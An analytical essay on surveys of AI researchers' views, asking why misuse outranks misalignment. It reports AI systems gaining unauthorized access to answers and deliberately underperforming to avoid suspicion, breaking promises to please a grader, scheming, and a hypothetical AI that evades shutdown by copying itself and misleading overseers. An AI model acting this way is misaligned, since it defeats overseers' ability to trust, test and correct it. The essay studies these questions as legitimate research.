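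A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the AI Impacts results, one commenter suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had never opened the survey. The commenter considered a 15% response rate too low to learn much from, noted that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%, and proposed surveying fewer people and paying each of them more. Grace replied that her team had already tried paying $100, which if anything lowered the response rate.

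Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated how far uneven response rates could skew the results. If a share *s* of respondents is worried about a risk, and worried people are *r* times as likely to respond as others, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. With *r* = 3, the true share would be about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. He thought an effect that strong was implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5. A difference of that size would make the true share about 30% if worried people were more likely to respond, or 50% if they were less likely.

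The same formula shows how much bias would overturn the ranking. Suppose 48% of respondents were seriously concerned about the misalignment catastrophe, a figure in the middle of the likely range. For the true share to match the 73% for dangerous groups, people worried about misalignment would have to be only a third as likely to respond as everyone else. To match the 86% for false information, they would have to be about a seventh as likely. The comparison of respondents with non-respondents doesn't suggest an effect that large.

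For response bias to explain the ranking, people worried about misalignment would also have to have been less likely to take part, which is improbable. AI Impacts thinks that safety researchers probably took part more readily than others, and a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. When the team asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied. Two of them gave reasons that included the consequences they expected from such research, one of which was that long-term risks get attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Both tendencies would make concern about misalignment look more common than it is. Correcting for this with *r* = 1.5 would lower the 48% to 38% and widen the gap.

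That calculation is too simple because it treats worry about misalignment as separate from other worries. Someone anxious about AI in general may be more willing to respond and may rate all eleven scenarios highly. This bias raises every score but mostly preserves the ranking. Christiano similarly says that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the level of any one answer.

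The direction of any self-selection bias is harder to judge for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection but don't estimate it. They didn't pay respondents, so interest in the subject probably affected who replied more than it did for AI Impacts, whose trial with and without the $50 found that payment raised the response rate substantially. The UCL invitations came from a university centre for responsible innovation, which may have appealed to researchers who already thought about AI's social effects. If so, the sample over-represents researchers concerned about misuse and societal harms, which partly explains misalignment's low share. The AI Impacts sample more likely over-represents researchers concerned about misalignment, yet its respondents still ranked misuse first.

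## Does a low rank mean that researchers think misalignment is unlikely?

Most researchers seem to think a catastrophe from misalignment is unlikely, but they give it a higher probability than its low rank suggests. In October 2023, the median respondent to an AI Impacts survey question gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

Many of the same people must also have been worried about false information. Of the respondents asked about control, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 86% of those who rated the eleven scenarios were seriously concerned about false information. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so both shares should hold for the whole sample, apart from sampling error. If so, at least 37% of respondents (51 + 86 − 100) held both views.

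### The probabilities

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one of the three versions of the extinction question. In an earlier question, which nearly everyone answered, they asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

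| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

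Opinion is very divided, which the medians alone don't show. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the version about control, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents must have answered 29% or more.

The question about high-level machine intelligence produced a much lower mean than the others. This is odd because it assumes that the technology will exist and covers any extremely bad outcome, which should if anything make the answers higher. Perhaps having to divide 100% among five outcomes made people think harder about the good ones. The median was still 5%, as in 2016 and 2022.

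It isn't clear how much of the 5% or 10% refers to literal extinction. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says the team added "disempowerment" to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's role without killing everyone. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and she suspects the share for literal extinction may be low.

A different worry is that people write "5%" when they mean something tiny. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that college graduates gave answers almost six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that people who meant a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also points out that many respondents gave answers far above 5%, which can hardly have meant something tiny, so the whole distribution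 would have to be wrong, not just its middle. Her argument is persuasive about the order of magnitude, though a 5% from someone who rarely makes forecasts may mean little more than "improbable, but I can't rule it out".

The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject do not explain the figure either.

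Other surveys give lower figures. In the 2019 AI governance survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of prediction. Lower answers are to be expected because that question excluded disempowerment and anything after 2100.

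Michael and colleagues (2022) asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. This scenario is closer to misalignment than to misuse, since the AI's decisions cause the catastrophe. But the question didn't specify how probable a catastrophe had to be to count as plausible.

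### Why did the narrower question get the higher answer?

The general question already includes loss of control, so consistent answers would satisfy:

P(extinction or disempowerment through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment through AI advances)

The medians, 10% and 5%, are in the wrong order. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so their answers should have satisfied the inequality, apart from some sampling error.

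The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answer. For the general version, slightly under half of respondents (47%) answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. For the version about control, slightly over half (51%) did, and the median was 10%.

The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, are a better guide to the size of the effect. Their difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same reversal appeared in 2022, when the means were 15.7% and 20.5% and the medians were again 5% and 10%.

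One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a general statement that includes it. The phrase "human inability to control" gives respondents a specific mechanism to imagine, which "future AI advances" does not. Respondents may also have misread the question as asking what would happen *if* people couldn't control advanced AI. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that people lose control and a one-in-three chance of disaster if they do. That researcher should answer 10%, but would answer 33% after misreading the question.

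Whatever the cause, these figures cannot show how much of the danger researchers attribute to misalignment. Subtracting the answer about control from the general answer should in principle leave the probability of catastrophe from other causes, including misuse, but subtracting the medians gives minus 5%. One can reasonably conclude only that researchers put the risk from loss of control somewhere in the same range as the risk from AI as a whole, and that they do not treat it as negligible.

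### How one set of beliefs gives different rankings

The scenario ratings mix likelihood with severity, and an example shows how much this matters.

A hypothetical researcher has fixed opinions about two risks over the next thirty years. She is almost sure that AI will spread a lot of false information and do moderate damage. She also sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, which she considers a hundred times as bad. The numbers in the table are invented, and the units of damage are arbitrary.

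| | False information | Misalignment catastrophe | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 95% | 5% | False information |
| Damage if it happens | 10 | 1,000 | |
| Expected harm (likelihood × damage) | 9.5 | 50 | Misalignment |
| Share of expected harm her work could prevent | 2% | 0.1% | |
| Expected harm her work could prevent | 0.19 | 0.05 | False information |

Her ranking depends on what she ranks by, even though she puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 5% in every case. If she ranks by likelihood, false information comes first by a wide margin. If she ranks by expected harm, misalignment comes first, as it would for any catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as the false information (95 ÷ 5). If she ranks by what she can do about each problem, false information comes first again, unless her work could prevent about 0.4% of the harm from misalignment instead of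 0.1%.

It is hard to tell which rule the respondents used, but many of those who put false information first were probably not ranking by expected deaths. If only a tenth of the median 10% answer for loss of control stands for literal extinction, that is a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, or 80 million expected deaths, and few people think deepfakes will kill that many. However, the scenario question covered thirty years while the question about control had no time limit, so someone who expects the danger much later could give it a low rating without being inconsistent. Respondents might also give little weight to a probability they had just guessed, which I think would be sensible.

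Some evidence supports the third rule. When Grace and colleagues asked about Russell's version of the misalignment argument, 57% of respondents said the problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. That could help explain why respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A researcher can believe that a problem is serious and still doubt that much can be done about it yet.

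### Misuse can be catastrophic too

Two of the five top scenarios, engineered viruses and authoritarian control, could be catastrophes on the scale of the outcomes in the extinction questions, so the ranking is not a choice between likely mild harms and unlikely grave ones.

A virus spreads without further help from whoever released it, so even a small group could do enormous damage if AI gave its members the expertise to design and produce one. The AI system would only have to follow their instructions.

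Authoritarian control could be permanent even if it isn't deadly. Rulers have usually depended on large numbers of soldiers, police and informers, who may refuse orders or change sides. If machines did most of the watching and enforcing, a government could survive without the loyalty of these people, and perhaps without much support from anyone. A few people would still be in charge, so it is debatable whether this counts as "disempowerment of the human species", but a respondent could easily have included it.

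The general extinction question covers both of these routes, so a researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking only of terrorists or dictators. Of the three versions, only the one about control measures fear of something like misalignment. It does so imperfectly, because people might lose control through careless competition between companies or states as well as through badly chosen goals.

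### Holding several worries at once

Researchers are often both optimistic and seriously worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

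Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found a similar mixture in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists in the United States in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and asked how likely AI was to bring various benefits and harms. They used latent profile analysis to group the scientists by the pattern of their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues give the results alongside those of a survey of the public.

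| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive (low risks, high benefits) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risks, low benefits) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

About half of the scientists were in one of the two profiles with high perceived risks. Four in five of those scientists also saw high benefits, compared with fewer than half of the members of the public who saw high risks. Among scientists, seeing AI as dangerous seems to have little to do with seeing it as useless, and a favourable view of AI is poor evidence that a scientist dismisses its risks.

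The harms in Bao and colleagues' questionnaire included worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs. People in a high-risk profile tended to rate several of these as likely. This is good evidence that researchers worry about several harms at once. It is only indirect evidence that misalignment is one of them, because none of the items described an AI system with the wrong goals.

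This matters for the UCL question, which allowed only one greatest worry. On the most generous count, 12% of the answers concerned misalignment. Suppose the UCL respondents would have given the same probabilities as the AI Impacts sample, in which 51% put the chance of catastrophe through loss of control at 10% or more. Then of every 100 UCL respondents, 51 would have given a chance that high, and at least 39 of those 51, or about three quarters, would have named something else as their greatest worry. The two samples differ, so the true fraction could be lower, but it would be small only if their opinions were very different.

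## Do researchers reject the idea of AI as an agent with its own goals?

Some researchers reject the idea, but too few to explain the ranking. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected some AI systems to find surprising ways to achieve goals, and the only trait they generally thought unlikely was power-seeking. In long interviews with a smaller group, more than half accepted at some point that advanced AI would have a reason to resist shutdown. Most of their common objections were about whether people could control such a system.

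### What the explanation predicts

Misuse requires only a capable tool and a person who wants to do harm with it, while a catastrophe from misalignment requires an agent that pursues the wrong goals over long periods and seeks power or resists correction. Someone who regards AI as a "controllable tool" will therefore rank misuse higher, however capable they expect the tool to become. Greater capability may even make misuse a greater concern relative to misalignment, because a malicious person can do more damage with a better tool.

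The agentic premises work like factors in a product, where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(catastrophe) = P(agent) × P(wrong goals) × P(seeks power) × P(people fail to stop it)

Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that developers will build such agents and 50% to each of the other three factors, for a product of 10%. If she lowers the chance of power-seeking from 50% to 10%, the product falls to 2%, while her estimate of the danger from fraud or engineered viruses stays the same. A colleague can also reach 2% by leaving power-seeking at 50% and being 90% sure that people would stop the agent. Both will rank misalignment low, but only the first does so because she rejects the premise that such agents would seek power.

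If doubt about agents explains the ranking, four things should be true:

- Researchers should doubt that future AI will behave like an agent much more than they doubt its abilities.
- They should regard the alignment problem as minor or unreal.
- When someone explains the argument to them, they should object to the idea of the agent more than to the idea that people will fail to control it.
- Researchers who expect very advanced AI should worry more about misalignment than those who don't, and the gap between misuse and misalignment should be small among them.

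### What respondents expected of AI in 2043

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. Of those, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", 81.4% that some would talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69.1% that some would often behave in ways that surprise people. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance", which the survey defined as 40–60%.

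The first prediction therefore holds for power-seeking but not for agency in general. Respondents were about as confident that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve goals as they were that it would converse like an expert. A system that finds such ways already behaves somewhat like an agent. Respondents may have imagined goals that a user sets, but a user also sets the goal of the factory controller that drains a river, a standard case of misalignment.

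Their doubt about power-seeking looks genuine, because a single power-seeking system anywhere in the world would have made the statement true. But "unlikely" covered 10% to 40%, so a respondent could choose it and still put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at 10%, the median answer. Grace and colleagues also stress that respondents reached no consensus, even on this trait.

The wording doesn't isolate misalignment either. An AI system that helps a general plan a coup takes actions to attain power, but on a person's orders. Respondents who counted such cases must have thought power-seeking against human wishes was even less likely.

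The ranking of the eleven scenarios fits this pattern. The scenario in which a system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for example by mismanaging an electricity grid, does not require the system to seek power, and it ranked seventh. The other misalignment scenario, in which systems with the wrong goals become very powerful, ranked tenth. Doubt about power-seeking would produce this order, but a single pair of scenarios is weak evidence, especially since the two also differ in how drastic they sound.

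### Did respondents dismiss the alignment problem?

Of the respondents who read Russell's argument, 54% called the problem at least very important, including 13% who considered it among the most important problems in the field. A majority (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

People who thought the argument was confused would probably not have called the problem very important, so the second prediction fails for at least 54% of respondents. The answers about difficulty also count against the prediction, but less clearly, because someone can call a problem hard without believing it will ever arise.

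These questions are an imperfect test of the agentic premises, because part of Russell's argument applies even to ordinary software.

The low value respondents placed on working on the problem today has at least two possible explanations. They may have thought the danger was distant, or doubted that anyone can design safeguards for a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two, but researchers gave both reasons when they explained their views at length.

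### What 97 researchers said in interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed machine learning researchers in February and early March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Gates (2022) recruited them by emailing people with papers at either of two leading conferences. The invitation did not mention risk, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The full set contains 97 interviews, including five with people whom others had recommended. The interviewees' median age was 30. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, and 38 were doctoral students.

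Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI system that runs a company. Its owners tell it to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. It notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It does its job better if it stays on, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If people have to approve each plan from a one-page memo, the system can leave out whatever might make them refuse.

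The table shows how the interviewees responded to each step of the argument. Gates's second and third claims both ended with "and this is dangerous".

| Claim | Gave an answer | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen eventually | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended | 95 | 55 | 58 |
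| Such systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown or limits on pursuing their goals | 91 | 55 | 51 |

Opinion was split almost evenly, and many people are in both of the last two columns because they wavered or changed their minds. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the claim about designers' intentions (55 + 58 − 95), and at least 15 did so for the claim about shutdown. At most 37 people accepted the claim about designers' intentions without ever rejecting it, and at most 40 did so for the claim about shutdown.

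Interviewees accepted the claim about shutdown at least as often as the claim about designers' intentions, although the shutdown claim depends much more on AI being an agent. This is surprising because Gates said in a June 2022 talk that interviewees were "much less agreeable" about shutdown. That talk drew on 86 interviews before the full analysis was ready. The final counts may also understate reluctance, since they include anyone who accepted a claim at any point.

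In Gates's interviews, 60% of those who answered accepted that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, a surprisingly high share given that most AI Impacts respondents thought power-seeking unlikely by 2043. But Gates didn't specify a date, so a person who expected such systems only in 2100 could accept the claim and still give a low probability for 2043. A system could also have an incentive without acting on it. And Gates often argued with the interviewees, which probably persuaded some of them.

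### What the interviewees objected to

Interviewees who rejected the claim about shutdown most often said that designers would choose an objective that doesn't create such incentives, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise the system. Some said that people could simply switch it off. Gates replied that a system able to reason as well as a person might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere through the internet, and that it might deceive its supervisors. Others suggested not telling the system that shutdown was possible, but Gates thought it would find out anyway through dealing with the world.

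Many interviewees who rejected the claim about designers' intentions said that normal progress in AI would solve the problem, or that people would test systems before releasing them. Some thought that alignment need not be perfect. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, but manage to live together despite their disagreements. Gates answered that most humans have little power and that people resemble one another far more than they would resemble an AI.

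Only some of these objections deny that AI will be an agent. An interviewee who said that "reward functions don't work this way" may have doubted that training produces goals at all, as may those who replied that AI would never be conscious. But researchers who rely on tests, supervisors or an off switch have accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI might behave in ways that need to be caught or stopped. They are assigning a lower value to the last factor in the formula, the chance that people fail to stop the system. This counts against the third prediction.

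Confidence in supervision is hard to reconcile with another result from the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% gave this better than even odds. Supervisors who cannot tell why a system acts can still watch what it does, but they would struggle to detect one that behaves well only when watched. The two samples contain different people, so possibly no one held both opinions.

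Of the 97 interviewees, 17 said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said AGI was less dangerous than other large threats, such as nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine while Gates was conducting the interviews, which may have influenced the second group. Gates did not routinely ask which risk was worse, so more people might have put misuse first if asked.

Many of the doubts don't seem to have been firm. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 24 of 58 interviewees said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. The share for the whole group would be lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved. But five to six months later, 51% of the 82 people who answered follow-up questions by email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers don't show which way their beliefs moved.

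If researchers doubted these claims because they were unfamiliar with agents, those who build agents should have doubted them less. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results, and its researchers routinely see programs exploit badly chosen rewards. Gates gives the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Among reinforcement learning researchers, 30% rejected the claim about designers' intentions, compared with 57% of computer vision researchers. The figures for the claim about shutdown were much closer, at 42% and 47%. Each group had only about 20 people, and Gates warns against trusting the comparisons between fields. They tentatively suggest that experience with agents makes researchers more likely to believe that goals can be badly specified, but has little effect on whether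 they believe an AI would try to preserve itself.

### Doubt about AGI and doubt about agents

Scepticism about AGI and scepticism about agents are separate views, though they are easy to confuse. Researchers can believe in AGI without accepting the agentic premises, because a system might answer any question as well as the best human expert and have no goal beyond the next answer. They can also worry about misaligned agents without expecting AGI, because an agent doesn't need to match people at everything to rewrite a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

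Many researchers have a narrower doubt, about whether present methods will lead to AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. These respondents might still expect a new method to produce AGI, and the survey statement is not about whether AI will have goals. The figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers reject the idea of AI as an agent.

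The UCL team asked respondents in mid-2024 whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind. Someone who thinks AGI is probable but not certain could also reasonably have disagreed.

This result fits poorly with the UCL team's account of the ranking. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But they infer this from the low share of answers about existential risk, so it cannot also explain why that share is low. Some respondents clearly did see AI this way, including one who wrote "Nothing, it's just a software." But only 1.4% of answers expressed no worry about AI, and half of the sample called AGI inevitable.

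Belief in AGI did go with more worry about misalignment. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the greatest worries of people who think AGI inevitable with those of people who don't:

| Greatest worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

The five-to-one ratio supports half of the fourth prediction. Sceptics could give only one answer and more of them chose hype, but that would explain little of the ratio. If the extra answers about hype had displaced all other worries in proportion, the 5% would have fallen only to about 4.6% (5 × 90/98).

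The other half of the prediction fails, because misalignment was still a minority concern among the believers. Only 5% of them named existential risk or alignment, or at most 10% if the 5% applies to each topic separately. By comparison, 18% to 20.5% of answers in the whole sample concerned misuse.

Believers were also more worried about privacy, which has no connection with AI agents, and they were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. That would be strange if "AGI" made most of them think of a machine that seeks power. Many of these researchers probably took the term to mean just very useful software.

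Gates's interviews show the same one-way relationship. Gates concludes that expecting AGI is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about the risks of advanced AI. Interviewees who thought AGI would never happen were less likely to accept the claims about designers' intentions and shutdown. But most who rejected at least one of the two claims still expected AGI, so something else must explain their doubts.

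### What later experiments show about the premises

In the 2022 talk, Gates said that the systems of the time did not reason well enough for incentives such as avoiding shutdown to arise, so interviewees who wanted to see an example before worrying had a fair point. Since then, several companies have reported behaviour in tests that is relevant to whether AI can be an agent with its own goals.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes controlled tests that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The two organisations found behaviour consistent with scheming in leading models from more than one developer.

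*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined how such a tendency might develop. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

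To separate them, Højmark and colleagues took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each version then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

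| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely than the earlier one. Across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style such as which quotation marks to use, the model also sided more with the grader as training went on. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set the preferences of two other parties against each other.

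This is good evidence for the premise that an AI's goals may be wrong. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that breaks promises to please its grader, but training produced that tendency as a side effect. The result also weakens the reply that designers would never choose such an objective, since nobody chose this one.

The promise-breaking test is much weaker evidence for long-term goals or power-seeking. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour, and they note that this tendency can vary between kinds of task. Their definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. They warn that in extreme cases a reward-seeking model might try to take over the grading process, but the test did not measure this.

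This work seems to weaken the case for the interviewees' faith in testing. A model that aims to please graders will tend to do well on safety tests too, because it treats them as another thing to pass. Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented in one of its own systems. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in leading models. The models may be better aligned, or only better at guessing what graders want.

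Anthropic, however, warns readers in a post on its Alignment Science Blog not to rely much on its estimates of how often bad behaviour occurs, because its search was designed to find interesting failures. The o3 copies that Højmark and colleagues tested had no safety training, so the percentages from those tests do not describe how a finished product behaves.

Respondents in 2023 and 2024 could not have known about these results. A researcher who reads them today has more reason to accept that training can produce the wrong goals, but could still doubt, without contradiction, that AI will seek power.

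### How much of the ranking can this explanation carry?

The UCL figures allow a rough estimate of how much the ranking would change if nobody doubted AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues don't specify whether the 5% and 1% cover existential risk and alignment together or each topic separately. Separate figures fit the survey's totals better, because combined figures would mean that people who were neutral about AGI named these topics about as often as believers did, or more often.

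Suppose that 5% of believers named each topic and that everyone in the sample had answered as the believers did. The table shows the effect under two extreme assumptions about how many answers mentioned both topics.

| | Actual share | Share if everyone answered like the believers | Part of the gap with misuse that would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer about existential risk also mentions alignment | 4.0% | 5% | 6–7% |
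| No answer mentions both | 7.4% | 10% | 20–25% |

Doubt about AGI would therefore account for at most a quarter of the gap, and perhaps much less. The estimate assumes that the share for misuse would stay at 18% to 20.5% and that belief in AGI causes the worry, though something else might cause both. It also uses belief in AGI as a stand-in for belief in agents, though the two match poorly. Doubt about power-seeking could explain more of the gap. To test this better, researchers could ask the same people how likely AI is to seek power and which risk worries them most, then check whether misuse still comes first among those who expect power-seeking.

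Probably only a minority of researchers completely reject the idea of AI as an agent with its own goals. A researcher who was sure that AI would always be a tool should have put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control near zero, but the median answer was 10%. Far more researchers accept that AI may pursue the wrong goals but think it unlikely to seek power, or expect people to stop it if it does.

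That milder doubt can lead researchers to rank misalignment lower without dismissing it, and it affects how they rank misuse much less. When an AI system pursues the wrong goal, its developers and users usually want to fix it, so a researcher can reasonably expect them to put a lot of effort into a fix. A criminal who uses a system for fraud is satisfied with how it works and will try to get around any safeguard.

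## Do researchers worry most about the harms they know best?

Familiarity probably explains part of the ranking, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. The public shares several of researchers' greatest worries, and many researchers have never studied the argument about misalignment. But researchers rank some dangers that nobody has yet seen above flaws they deal with at work. Among those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was still 5%.

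The explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that present harms are vivid to researchers because they keep seeing examples of them. The second is that researchers overlook or misjudge the misalignment argument because they don't know it.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. It works well when common events are the easiest to remember, but it leads people to overrate dangers that are vivid or often in the news.

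### Do researchers and the public share the same worries?

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. The two groups did differ on benefits, as 36% of the British public didn't believe AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. But both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top harms.

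The match could come from both groups reading the same news or from both judging the risks soundly. Some of it also comes from the list, because both groups chose from options the ONS had written, and people with quite different worries look more alike when they can't name their own. O'Donovan and colleagues add that their sample was global while the ONS's was British, and that researchers probably understood some of the terms more technically than the ONS's respondents did.

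An American comparison of AI experts with the public helps to separate the two explanations. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports surveys that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, ran between August and October 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from the public and 1,013 experts who had written or presented work for at least one of 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from technical research to business and ethics. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned.

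| Concern | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Experts were less than half as likely as the public to be very worried about job losses. Journalists write about job losses often, so this suggests that experts don't simply absorb their worries from the news. They also seem to have used what they know about the technology. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public.

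Some of the difference, though, may arise because people who expect to gain from a technology worry less about other people's jobs. McClain and colleagues found that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

Shared judgement therefore explains the two groups' agreement on inaccurate information and bias slightly better than exposure to the same news does, but the surveys can't rule out either explanation. Anyone who uses a chatbot can discover that it invents facts, so both groups may have learned about this problem from experience.

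Experience with AI doesn't always increase worry. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered American voters. The third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. The AI researchers had far more experience than either group, but were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

Researchers may not realise how close their views are to the public's. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Because the question was about future risks, many respondents may have been thinking of rogue machines rather than deepfakes.

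### Do the top worries come from researchers' own work?

Machine learning researchers know some of AI's faults better than anyone else. They see models give wrong answers, they struggle to explain models' decisions, and they find bias in training data. If first-hand knowledge determined how they rank AI's harms, these problems should be at the top.

In the UCL answers, researchers name misuse as their greatest worry more often than the harms they know best. Bias accounts for 4.5% of the greatest worries, poor performance for 4.0%, unexplained "black box" models for 3.8% and problems with training data for 1.1%. Together these cover at most 13.4% of the answers, since some answers may have more than one of these codes. Misuse accounts for roughly 18% to 20.5%, although most researchers presumably have little to do with criminals or propagandists at work.

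The AI Impacts ratings show a similar pattern. Bias in hiring systems, a well-documented harm, ranked below dangerous groups using AI to engineer viruses. Researchers can't have based their worry about engineered viruses on cases they had seen, but they might have based it on the COVID-19 pandemic, which made the damage a virus can do easy to imagine.

Films have made machines that turn on people one of the most vivid dangers, so vividness alone doesn't explain the low rank of misalignment either. The films may even have hurt the case for worrying about misalignment, since researchers can dismiss a scenario for being easy to picture. One respondent to Field's survey said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field suspects that such cartoonish versions are better known, even among experts, than the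 technical research on alignment.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues compared experts' ratings of how severe AI risks were with their choices of top concerns. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they had relevant expertise, but each could choose three top concerns from all 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may have been more salient, or that experts cared about things the severity scale didn't capture.

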